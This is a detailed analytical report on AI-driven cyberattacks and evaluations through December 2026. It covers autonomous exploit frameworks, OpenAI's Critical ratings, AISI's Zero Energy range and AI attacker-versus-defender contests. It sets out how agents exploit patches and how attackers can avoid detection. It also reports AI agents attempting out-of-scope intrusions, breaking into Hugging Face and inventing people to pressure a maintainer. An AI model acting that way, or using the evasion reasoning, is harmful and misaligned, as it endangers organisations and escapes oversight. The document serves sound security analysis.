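The ten days of disruption are also a poor measure of how much the attackers achieved, because the Commission caused at least some of it by taking several applications offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand, according to Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The Commission did notify some affected individuals. Officials did not explain which parts of the attack the AI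 had carried out, so the case shows that attackers used AI against a major institution, but not that AI completed an intrusion there.

American officials later connected ARTEX to more sensitive targets. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used it to break into systems at several government agencies. The systems included the FBI's National Crime Information Center database, which police across the country use, and networks at the Department of Agriculture. The officials were also "quite confident" that hackers linked to China had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

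Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) quotes a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who said that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. China routinely denies such accusations.

If the officials are right, ARTEX helped attackers get into organisations with far better security than a small company's. But an unclassified system is easier to reach than the CIA's classified networks. In early December, the extent of the break-ins was still unclear, and officials had not said publicly how much of the work ARTEX did.

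### exploit_agent: from a published fix to an attack

Google changed its assessment on 16 November, after finding a system it named exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. The system's operators had connected it to several language models, some of them commercial frontier models and others running locally.

The system monitors popular web applications for security patches. When a developer publishes one, AI agents compare the code before and after the patch to identify the flaw it fixes. They draft an exploit, which the system runs automatically. The exploit can work against organisations that have not installed the patch.

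A patch narrows the search for a flaw, as did the written descriptions that GPT-4 relied on in 2024. It can be more useful than a description because it shows which lines of code were wrong. Google therefore thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim AI at patched flaws than to search for zero-days. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that release notes and public research often contain further clues.

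The comparison runs continuously, and the system can use an exploit without anyone's approval. On this basis, Google wrote that attackers had automated both the search for flaws and their exploitation "without a human in the loop", which it had not seen before. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Claude had to wait for an operator's approval before using its exploit to enter the network.

People did build exploit_agent and set it up. According to a comment in its configuration file, users should enter the language models' access keys in that file and not in a chat. Google's claim is about what happened once the system was running.

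### How many stages ran without a person?

Otto reported that Google's analysts believed AI had run the whole attack without any human involvement, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also held tools for other parts of the attack chain, but their presence does not show who or what started them.

| Part of the attack | What Google found | Shown to run without a person? |
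|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | Agents that compare code before and after a patch | Yes |
| Initial access | Automatic use of the finished exploit | Yes |
| Keeping a foothold | Scripts that install webshells, small programs for controlling a web server from afar | No |
| Credential theft | Scripts that guess passwords | No |
| Preparing lateral movement | Scripts that explore an internal network | No |
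| Objective | Victims' data on the attackers' server | No |

The public evidence for autonomy is therefore strongest up to the moment of entry. After that, exploit_agent may have started the scripts itself, or a person may have looked at each new victim and decided what to run. Ordinary software could also have run the scripts in a fixed order, without a person or an AI model making any decisions.

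For many websites the distinction may not matter much. If a site keeps its customer records on the same server as the vulnerable application, an attacker who breaks into the application may be able to read them. The attack then needs no lateral movement and perhaps no extra privileges, so an automatic exploit and one script could complete it. An attack on Tarnbrook's design files, which are on a separate network, would take many more steps and decisions.

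### Chosen victims or any unpatched website?

The stolen data and other traces pointed mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This suggests the attackers chose their targets to some extent, since an indiscriminate search for vulnerable sites would normally find victims in many countries and industries.

Most other features of the operation look like mass exploitation. The system starts with a flaw in widely used software, and the flaw determines which sites it can break into. The attackers also had a script that removed rivals' webshells, which they would need only if other criminals had already broken into the same sites. This suggests the targets were poorly protected.

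The two kinds of evidence are consistent if the attackers gave the system a large list of French sites, or favoured software that many French publishers use, and then broke into whichever sites were vulnerable. That would be mass exploitation within a preferred group of victims, which is much easier than breaking into one particular broadcaster because the attackers can ignore every site that has installed the patch.

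Google inferred from comments in the code, including the one about access keys, that the attackers spoke Russian. It did not name a group or a state. The comments are reasonable evidence of the language of whoever wrote or adapted the software, but attackers share and copy code, so those who used it may not have written the comments. A Russian speaker also need not live in Russia or work for its government.

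Google considers it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using such frameworks, because the tools are easy to adopt and to extend with new exploits, and can attack on a huge scale. Two other cases from the autumn show how quickly this can happen and how much of the output is useless.

In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut print-management servers. Once the flaws were public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations and probably also relied on AI-written exploits. Riley reports that at one of them the attackers went from their first foothold to control of the network's administrator accounts within minutes.

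In the second case, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Exploits had become easy to write, but checking them still took work. Security researchers need a safe copy of the software to test an exploit, whereas a criminal can run a doubtful one against real websites and see where it succeeds.

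### More attacks, the same weaknesses

Eight days after Google announced "the era of autonomous attacks", the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said it had found no new weaknesses behind the rise. It also said that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" and that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, according to Martin.

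The NCSC named ARTEX as the main framework and also named CAIRN, PentAGI and three others. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity by agents or people, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. So even where agents got in alone, a person sometimes carried out the rest of the intrusion.

Google and the NCSC can both be right because Google described who does the work and the NCSC described which weaknesses the attackers use. The frameworks don't need a new kind of flaw to gain the advantages the NCSC lists, which are working faster than people, searching more thoroughly, learning immediately from failure and costing little.

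Suppose that 2% of 10,000 companies have left a password or an access key where outsiders can find it. A person who can check 20 companies a day will find about two victims in a five-day week. Agents that check all 10,000 in the same week will find 200, a hundred times as many. The mistake is an old one, and a human attacker could have exploited it at any of these companies.

Speed has a similar effect on patched flaws. Suppose that each week half of the organisations that still lack a patch install it. An attacker who needs two weeks to write an exploit will find 25% of the organisations still vulnerable. One who needs a day will find about 91%, more than three and a half times as many possible victims for the same flaw.

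An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. This figure seems harder to reconcile with the NCSC's finding, but it covers all kinds of attackers and does not show how many of the flaws AI found, while the NCSC was describing the incidents with agentic frameworks that it had seen. A zero-day can also be a familiar type of mistake that nobody had noticed in a particular program.

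The NCSC might also have missed some attacks. The frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, so quieter operations, perhaps against better-protected organisations, would be less likely to appear in its evidence. Although the weaknesses were old, the agency's early December publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

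By November, attackers could probably automate an entire intrusion if they did not care who the victim was. Suppose an automated system can complete an attack on only one company in a hundred. An attacker who wants only Tarnbrook's design files has a 99% chance of failing, but one who uses the same system against 5,000 companies will complete about 50 intrusions without human help.

Most of those 50 companies would be easier to attack than a typical company because an old flaw was still open, an administrator had reused a password, or the valuable data was on the first machine the agents reached. The hardest stages of the attack would then be easy or unnecessary. Tarnbrook could avoid most such attacks by installing patches quickly and removing the technician's old login. Those steps might not stop an attacker who specifically wanted its design files and was willing to keep trying.

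## August to December 2026: tests against better-defended targets

Most of the real attacks of 2026 exploited reused passwords, missing patches and other old weaknesses, so they were little guide to how AI models would do against a well-protected target. Between August and December, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI tested new models on such targets, including a current browser, an operating system and a simulated company network with a design that security experts had reviewed.

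### Two ways to be rated Critical

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to decide which precautions a new model needs. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition requires it to find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, hardened systems and exploit them "without human intervention". The whole-attack condition requires it to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

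The zero-day condition describes one component skill at an extreme level, while the whole-attack condition describes the complete chain. A model that met only the zero-day condition might break through Tarnbrook Valves' fully patched remote-login page but then fail to find its way through the office computers. If it met only the whole-attack condition, it might never find an unknown flaw, but it could still steal the design files by working out an unexpected route through old logins and careless permissions.

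A safety policy can reasonably treat the two as equally serious, because experienced attackers could use a supply of zero-days immediately. But the rating alone does not show whether a model can complete an intrusion.

The conditions also require different amounts of evidence. To meet the zero-day condition, a model has to succeed against "many" systems. The whole-attack condition sets no number of targets and no success rate, so a few successful attacks could arguably meet it.

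### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

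OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is close to the zero-day condition, although that condition's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter. The explanation mentions the whole-attack condition only when listing both conditions.

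The best evidence came from long tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they could not point Astra at a promising part of the program or stop it from pursuing dead ends. People who search for flaws with AI usually give the model this kind of guidance, as Google's team did when it chose code changes for Big Sleep in 2024.

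One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours Astra had a working series of exploits, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. To do this, it had to escape the browser's sandbox, which confines code from websites to limit the damage a flaw can do.

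The other target was the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how many flaws the exploit used. *Path to Astra* describes a combination of several, while the system card reports that Astra found several but needed only one.

If a Tarnbrook employee opened a malicious web page, the first kind of exploit would give an attacker a foothold, and the second kind could turn it into administrator rights. However, nobody asked Astra to then steal login details, move to another machine or look for anything of value. The tests are therefore strong evidence of component skill. They are also indirect evidence about whole attacks, because working towards one goal for 41 hours requires some of the persistence that models lacked in 2025.

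It is harder to say whether Astra had succeeded against "many" hardened systems. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also had benchmark results, including two zero-days that Astra found in Chrome's V8 engine while working on 20 recent flaws. On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke ten of 22 targets: four of five programs that run other software, five of 14 that read complicated files, and one of three that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI notes that its own systems use similar software only as a first layer of protection, with stronger barriers behind it.

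So the rating was a judgment about an unclear boundary, and OpenAI had reasons to favor either rating. A Critical rating makes a model look powerful, but it also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and at first to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The rating measures only what a model can do. To test what models tend to do, OpenAI simulated the exploit-writing benchmark that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting systems outside the task. Without its safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests. Astra never tried, although it was much better at hacking.

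OpenAI soon gave other models the same rating. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for Sol using the same harness. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Like the earlier results, these measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws.

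GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, both rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so a cheaper model reached the Critical level less than eleven weeks after the first Critical model came out.

### One tester, separate tasks and whole scenarios

Irregular measured GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills and on their ability to carry out a whole attack. Results of these two kinds are usually hard to compare, because different organisations measure them in different ways.

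| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench: scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

CyScenarioBench is the company's private set of multi-stage attacks, in which a model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from failures. Sol was already good at most of the separate tasks but completed only about a quarter of its attempts at these scenarios. Astra had no failures on separate network attacks and exploitation tasks but completed only about six in ten of its attempts at a whole scenario.

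Sol's result could come from small failure rates compounding across steps. If a scenario had 12 steps and Sol succeeded at each 90% of the time, roughly the average of its 94% and 85%, it would finish 28% of its attempts, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation doesn't explain Astra's result, because at 100% per step it would finish every attempt. To finish 59% of them, Astra would need a success rate of about 96% per step.

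Something the network and exploitation tasks did not measure must therefore have stopped Astra. The steps inside a scenario may be harder than the separate tasks, or Astra may sometimes have chosen a bad route or lost track of the attack.

Detection is another possible cause, since the networks in CyScenarioBench include monitoring tools that react to an intruder. But Astra's success rate on the scenarios was more than double Sol's, while their evasion scores were almost the same. Poor evasion can't have been Sol's main obstacle, because it would have held Astra back too. It may account for a larger share of Astra's failures.

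Evasion was the weakest of the separate skills. Astra solved 20 of the 22 separate tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must have tested evasion.

Astra did better than Sol on whole scenarios partly because it solved more of them and partly because it was more consistent. On the scenarios that each model solved at least once, Sol succeeded in 45% of its attempts and Astra in 66%. Astra therefore still failed about a third of the time on attacks it was able to complete, which would matter more to an attacker with only one chance than to one who could start again.

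### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular's third test, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular gives the model an objective but does not plant a weakness or prepare a route to the objective. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, and others require it to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34 (15%).

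| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty labels, which were predictions, do not match the models' results. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly with each level up to Hard. Experts' expectations are evidently a rough guide to which challenges will be difficult for a model.

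The Elite level has only seven challenges, according to the system card. If these had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder. But a model that solves one in five such challenges on average would still fail all seven about 21% of the time, so failing all seven does not establish that Astra was unable to solve Elite challenges.

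Astra found several zero-days during the test. One, in a widely used open-source database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attack would also have needed a way to escape it.

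Solutions had also become cheaper. The system card puts Astra's cost per solution at about a third of Sol's across all of Irregular's tests, assuming the same price per token for both models.

Irregular concluded that Astra could endanger real systems, but saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, so the two assessments seem to conflict. AISI's test of a whole network made it more urgent to resolve this apparent conflict.

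### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest is Zero Energy, the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its builders worked out how attackers might get in and designed the defences accordingly. Experts then reviewed the security of the design.

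The most important change in Zero Energy was that AISI did not plant a route to the objective. The builders tried to leave no weaknesses, so a model had to find a mistake that the experts had missed, and there was no guarantee that one existed. In The Last Ones, as in a CTF, the builders had put in weaknesses and knew that an attack could succeed.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to remain difficult "for a lot longer". Models solved it the first time AISI used it.

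GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate as low as about 74% could do the same by luck. Even a 74% success rate would be a large change from Sol. For comparison, the later version of Mythos had completed the much easier Last Ones in six of ten runs.

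Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Its median cost of a success was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, a drop of about 60% between two models that OpenAI released less than eleven weeks apart. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a human professional, $168 would pay for less than three hours of work.

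Some news coverage contrasted the five hours the model needed to break into the network with the five months people had needed to build it. Thesis9 points out that these are different tasks. A fair comparison would require human attackers to try the same network.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI observed both versions of Astra doing "original and experimental security research". The models formed ideas about where the network might be weak, tested those ideas and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash had often fallen back on generic attacks in 2025.

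Astra's perfect record here is surprising next to its 59% on CyScenarioBench, since Zero Energy was supposed to be exceptionally hard. At least two differences between the tests could explain this. Irregular's networks include monitoring tools that react, whereas nobody was watching Zero Energy. Zero Energy also had no planned route, so there was no particular step that every attacker had to get past. If its builders overlooked several mistakes, a model that got stuck on one could look for another.

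### What the result depends on

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off to find out what they could do. The public does not get this version. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to get around that training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse. The results on Zero Energy therefore apply to an attacker who gets past all of these protections, or who one day obtains an equally capable model without them, such as an open-weight model.

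The network had automatic security controls but no active defenders, so the test did not measure whether Astra could stay hidden or keep its access once someone noticed it.

A setup error also made the attack easier by giving the models initial access to more of the internal network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The range was meant to test the break-in as well, so the 23 successes cover only the later part of the attack chain.

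The error matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start inside the network without passwords. Starting from similar positions, models sometimes took over a weak network in the spring and later took over a much stronger one every time.

The missing break-in stage matters more for any claim about attacks from outside. If Astra had needed to break in first and could do so only half the time, it would have succeeded about six times instead of 12. Breaking in is easy at many companies, as at Tarnbrook, but it could be among the hardest stages at a well-protected company, which puts much of its effort into keeping outsiders out. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and another inside it to separate the two cases.

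Other features of the range probably made it harder than a real network. It had no employees, so the models could not send anyone a deceptive email or find a password that someone had reused. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. But Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, so the models had less to search.

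AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they did here. That is reasonable for attacks on similar networks, because a model that succeeds in every run has not reached its limit. But the results don't show that the models would do as well when people are actively defending the network.

### Does Zero Energy meet the whole-attack condition?

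AISI believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the whole-attack condition. Before these results, the public evidence for the rating was mainly zero-days and exploits.

Astra clearly met two parts of the condition, since it received only a high-level goal and devised the attack itself. The network also counts as hardened under most definitions, because its builders followed standard defensive practices and had the design reviewed. The condition does not require defenders who respond, so their absence does not lower the rating, though whether defenders respond matters a great deal to a real company.

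The weak point is the term "end-to-end", because the attack started inside the network and so skipped the first stages. Astra had shown that it could break into a browser or a database server, which are common ways in, but only in separate tests. Given the results of such tests since 2023, a model should not be assumed to be able to combine two things it does well. Zero Energy is strong evidence that Astra can plan and complete every stage after the foothold on an unwatched network. Confirming the rest would require repeating the test from outside the network.

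### How could Astra beat a hardened network but not "fully hardened targets"?

A newer model cannot be the explanation. GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular tested, solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

The simplest answer is that the two organisations tested different kinds of target. FrontierCyber consists mostly of attacks on individual products, such as a browser or a phone. Specialists may have spent years removing flaws from such a product and adding barriers that limit the damage from any that remain. Zero Energy is a network of many machines and services. Someone has to connect and configure them and decide who may log in to each, and they can make mistakes at any of these steps even if every product is sound.

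Even if Tarnbrook bought the most secure laptops and servers available, a technician's login could still open both the office computers and the server shared with the engineers. An attacker who used that login would not need to break the security of any of those products.

The multiplication of probabilities that makes long attacks difficult works against the defender here. If Tarnbrook's network had 40 connections and permissions that mattered, and each had a 5% chance of containing a usable mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 87%. The attacker would still have to find it, and AISI saw Astra do this kind of patient search.

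Differences in effort may explain why OpenAI's experts saw successes against hardened products and Irregular did not. OpenAI let Astra work on a single browser for 41 hours, with up to 64 helpers, web access and the highest reasoning setting. Irregular ran 226 challenges without internet access, and if it allowed less computing for each, some of the failed attempts might have succeeded if they had run longer. Irregular also does not define "fully hardened", so its targets may have been better protected than OpenAI's.

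Hardening still helps. Most of the Medium and Hard products in FrontierCyber withstood Astra, as did all seven Elite ones. But hardening one product does not protect the network around it, and the designers of Zero Energy had more time and expert advice than most companies have. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

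## December 2026: what a solved test network still leaves out

Two OpenAI models took over the simulated network Zero Energy in every completed run, but nobody was watching the network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

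An attacker seeking Tarnbrook Valves' design files would have to get in from outside, search a network that employees use every day, and either hide from the security staff or finish before they react. The attacker would have to recognise the right files and have some use for them. A spy might need to stay hidden for weeks, and a saboteur would need to understand the factory's machinery. Much of the evidence on these abilities comes from models older than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

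### The arithmetic of detection

An alarm stops an attack only if a person or a program acts on it in time. If each of an attacker's actions has an independent chance *d* of raising an alarm that stops the attack, the chance of completing *n* actions is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a quick theft of 300 actions and to a spy who takes 20 actions a day for 90 days, or 1,800 actions.

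| Chance of an effective alarm per action | 300 actions unseen | 1,800 actions unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 74% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 84% |

A model with a 1% alarm rate and one with a 0.1% rate score the same on a range without defenders. In a monitored network, the first would complete the quick theft undetected about one time in 20, and the second about three times in four.

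Retries are also less useful in a watched network. On AISI's ranges a failed attempt used up only tokens, but with defenders present it may give the attacker away. In a chain of 32 steps with a 90% success rate per try, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. If each failed try has a 10% chance of raising an effective alarm, the 72% falls to 54%, and if that chance is 50%, it falls to 16%. One retry is still worth making at those rates, but an attacker who guesses 50,000 passwords, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of raising an effective alarm, will stay undetected less than 1% of the time.

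Real alarms are not independent, because they depend on whether Tarnbrook's security software recognises the attacker's method. An attacker can use an unrecognised method repeatedly without raising an alarm, but a recognised one may raise an alarm on first use. Noisy attacks will therefore go unnoticed, and careful ones will fail at once, more often than the formula predicts.

An attacker who sets off alarms can still succeed by working fast if defenders respond slowly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged almost three actions a minute, a rate at which 300 actions take about 100 minutes. If each action has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, there is an even chance of at least one alarm within 69 actions, or about 23 minutes. Defenders who can cut the attacker off within half an hour of the first alarm will usually stop the intrusion in time. If nobody reads the alarm until Monday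 morning, the attacker will already have finished. Speed helps a spy much less, because a spy needs to stay in the network after defenders have had time to read the alarm.

### Models against live defenders

Between October 2025 and June 2026, researchers at Alias Robotics, which developed CAIBench, published results from three sets of contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. The company makes one of the defending models and the software that ran the agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

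In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. As in CAIBench, each team had one agent to attack and another to defend by making repairs. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent received only an address.

Attackers broke in on 28.3% of the 46 occasions (two per match), and defenders fixed at least one flaw on 54.3%. But defenders fixed a flaw and kept every service running on only 23.9%, so more than half of those who fixed something had a service fail during the match. They did both and also kept the attacker out on only 15.2%. Neither 23.9% nor 15.2% differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

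By April 2026 the company had moved on to whole networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same networks with and without an AI defender. The table gives the results when Opus 4.6 also defended.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Whole network defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags | None |
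| 30 machines, one hour | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags | None |
| Company range | 11 of 13 machines | Not tested | 45% fewer machines |
| Military range | All 16 machines | Not tested | None |

These effects are large, but the defenders had favourable conditions. They knew the network's layout and held its administrator passwords, and on the company and military ranges they had a 30-minute head start. On the 30-machine network they won by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any server. The test did not penalise this, but a real company that did it would stop its own business as well as the intruder.

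Defending a single machine achieved little because the attacker could usually take another route. Quick detection was not enough either. On the company range, a smaller model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The third set of contests shows most clearly how visible the attackers were. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more contests on the company and military ranges. Opus 4.6 attacked for about five and a half hours in each, and they instructed it to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups.

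The attackers won all ten contests on the company range, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In the narrowest win, the attacker took only two firewalls, which does not meet the study's own definition of a compromise. A better defender limited the damage. The attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did.

On the military range, the defenders won nine contests and drew one. We can infer little about the defenders from this, because an attacker with no opponent had previously needed about 48 hours to take over the whole range, compared with 4 hours for the company range. But Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers, because they had run out of new approaches and were repeating their scans. The researchers attribute the result to the strict separation between parts of the network, which held regardless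 of which model defended it.

The defenders took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to detect an attacker, and in three contests they never did. One defender missed more than 80,000 password guesses. Another never detected an attacker running the same model, which took over eight machines and the company network's central account system in 84 minutes.

None of the attackers used the usual ways of hiding, such as disguising their traffic or erasing their traces, even when imitating groups known for stealth. But in eight of the ten company contests, they took over the defenders' own tool for managing machines, using a login that nobody had changed. This made them less visible, because commands sent through such a tool can look like routine administration, but it was possible only because the network was badly configured.

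An attacker may also have to change its plan when defenders change tactics. In *Simulating Red Team and Blue Team in Enterprise Networks Using Agentic AI*, Bahrami simulated defenders who switched partway through an attack from waiting for alerts to acting first. An agent that planned with a language model still succeeded in 56.7% of attempts, while agents that could not adapt never succeeded. A thesis simulation is weak evidence about real security teams, but it suggests that better planning helps against active defenders too.

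GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and was the strongest attacker in the company's contests. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at Irregular's monitored scenarios but scored 52% on evasion. Neither figure measures how Astra would do against a security team that had several hours to respond.

### Staying hidden for weeks

A contest that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether a model could keep its access for a month. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that researchers had paid little attention to the stages of an attack that require stealth or long-term awareness. *Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026) tested attacking agents, which left the kinds of traces that standard security software looks for. It did not measure how easily defenders could detect the agents, but proposed doing so as the next step.

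Real cases add little evidence about whether AI agents can stay hidden in a network for long without human direction. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 but were conspicuous throughout. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' harness could resume an intrusion days later, but people directed the campaign.

A long stay also takes different work from a long attack. Tarnbrook might replace the computer that holds the foothold, or the technician might choose a new password, and the intruder would have to notice and restore access without drawing attention. But an AI agent needs almost no resources to wait. If each action had a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, a spy who took two actions a day instead of 20 would have an 84% chance of remaining unseen for 90 days, up from 17%. It is unknown whether a model would show such restraint,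 since testers have mostly rewarded models for getting to the end.

### Getting in, and finding the way around

Evidence about breaking in from outside is much better and more recent. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a valid login used by an intruder, or an attack on a remote-access service. By the summer of 2026, models had used flaws and stolen logins to enter real organisations, and by November exploit_agent was automatically using published patches to break in.

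Deceptive messages are the least tested of the four. In *Synthetic APTs*, one attacker sent some but got no response. During AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to give in. The incident shows that the model will try to deceive people, but one failure is little evidence of how often such attempts would work.

AISI has yet to repeat Zero Energy from a starting point outside the network.

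The effects of network size and cloud systems are less uncertain, because real attacks have involved both. OpenAI's agents moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters with stolen cloud credentials, and in the same month the attackers in Taiwan mapped 21 connected government systems. In 2025, ARTEMIS searched a university network of 8,000 machines, though the staff approved activity they would normally have blocked. A bigger network takes longer to search but also contains more security mistakes.

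Real users' ordinary activity gives an intruder something to blend into, but users also phone the help desk when their computers behave strangely, which can expose the intruder.

### Industrial equipment

The public evidence on attacks against industrial systems is thin. The best evidence comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a plant, which a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed in three of ten runs in May 2026.

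*BlueSTAR* (2026), published in September, tested an AI defender on company networks connected to real industrial controllers with physical effects. The defender combines a fast part that takes limited actions with a slower part that reasons about the attack and remembers earlier events. This division makes sense where a hasty response could stop a pump, but testing a defender does not establish what an AI attacker could do.

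To cause the damage they want, an attacker inside a plant's network would still have to know what each controller does, what the operators will see, and which safety systems will intervene. A model can read the manuals, but much of this depends on how engineers set up that particular site.

A failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Constantin's account does not mention any use of AI in the attack. The attack shows how many people a successful intrusion could affect, and that human attackers also fail.

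### Choosing a target and using what is taken

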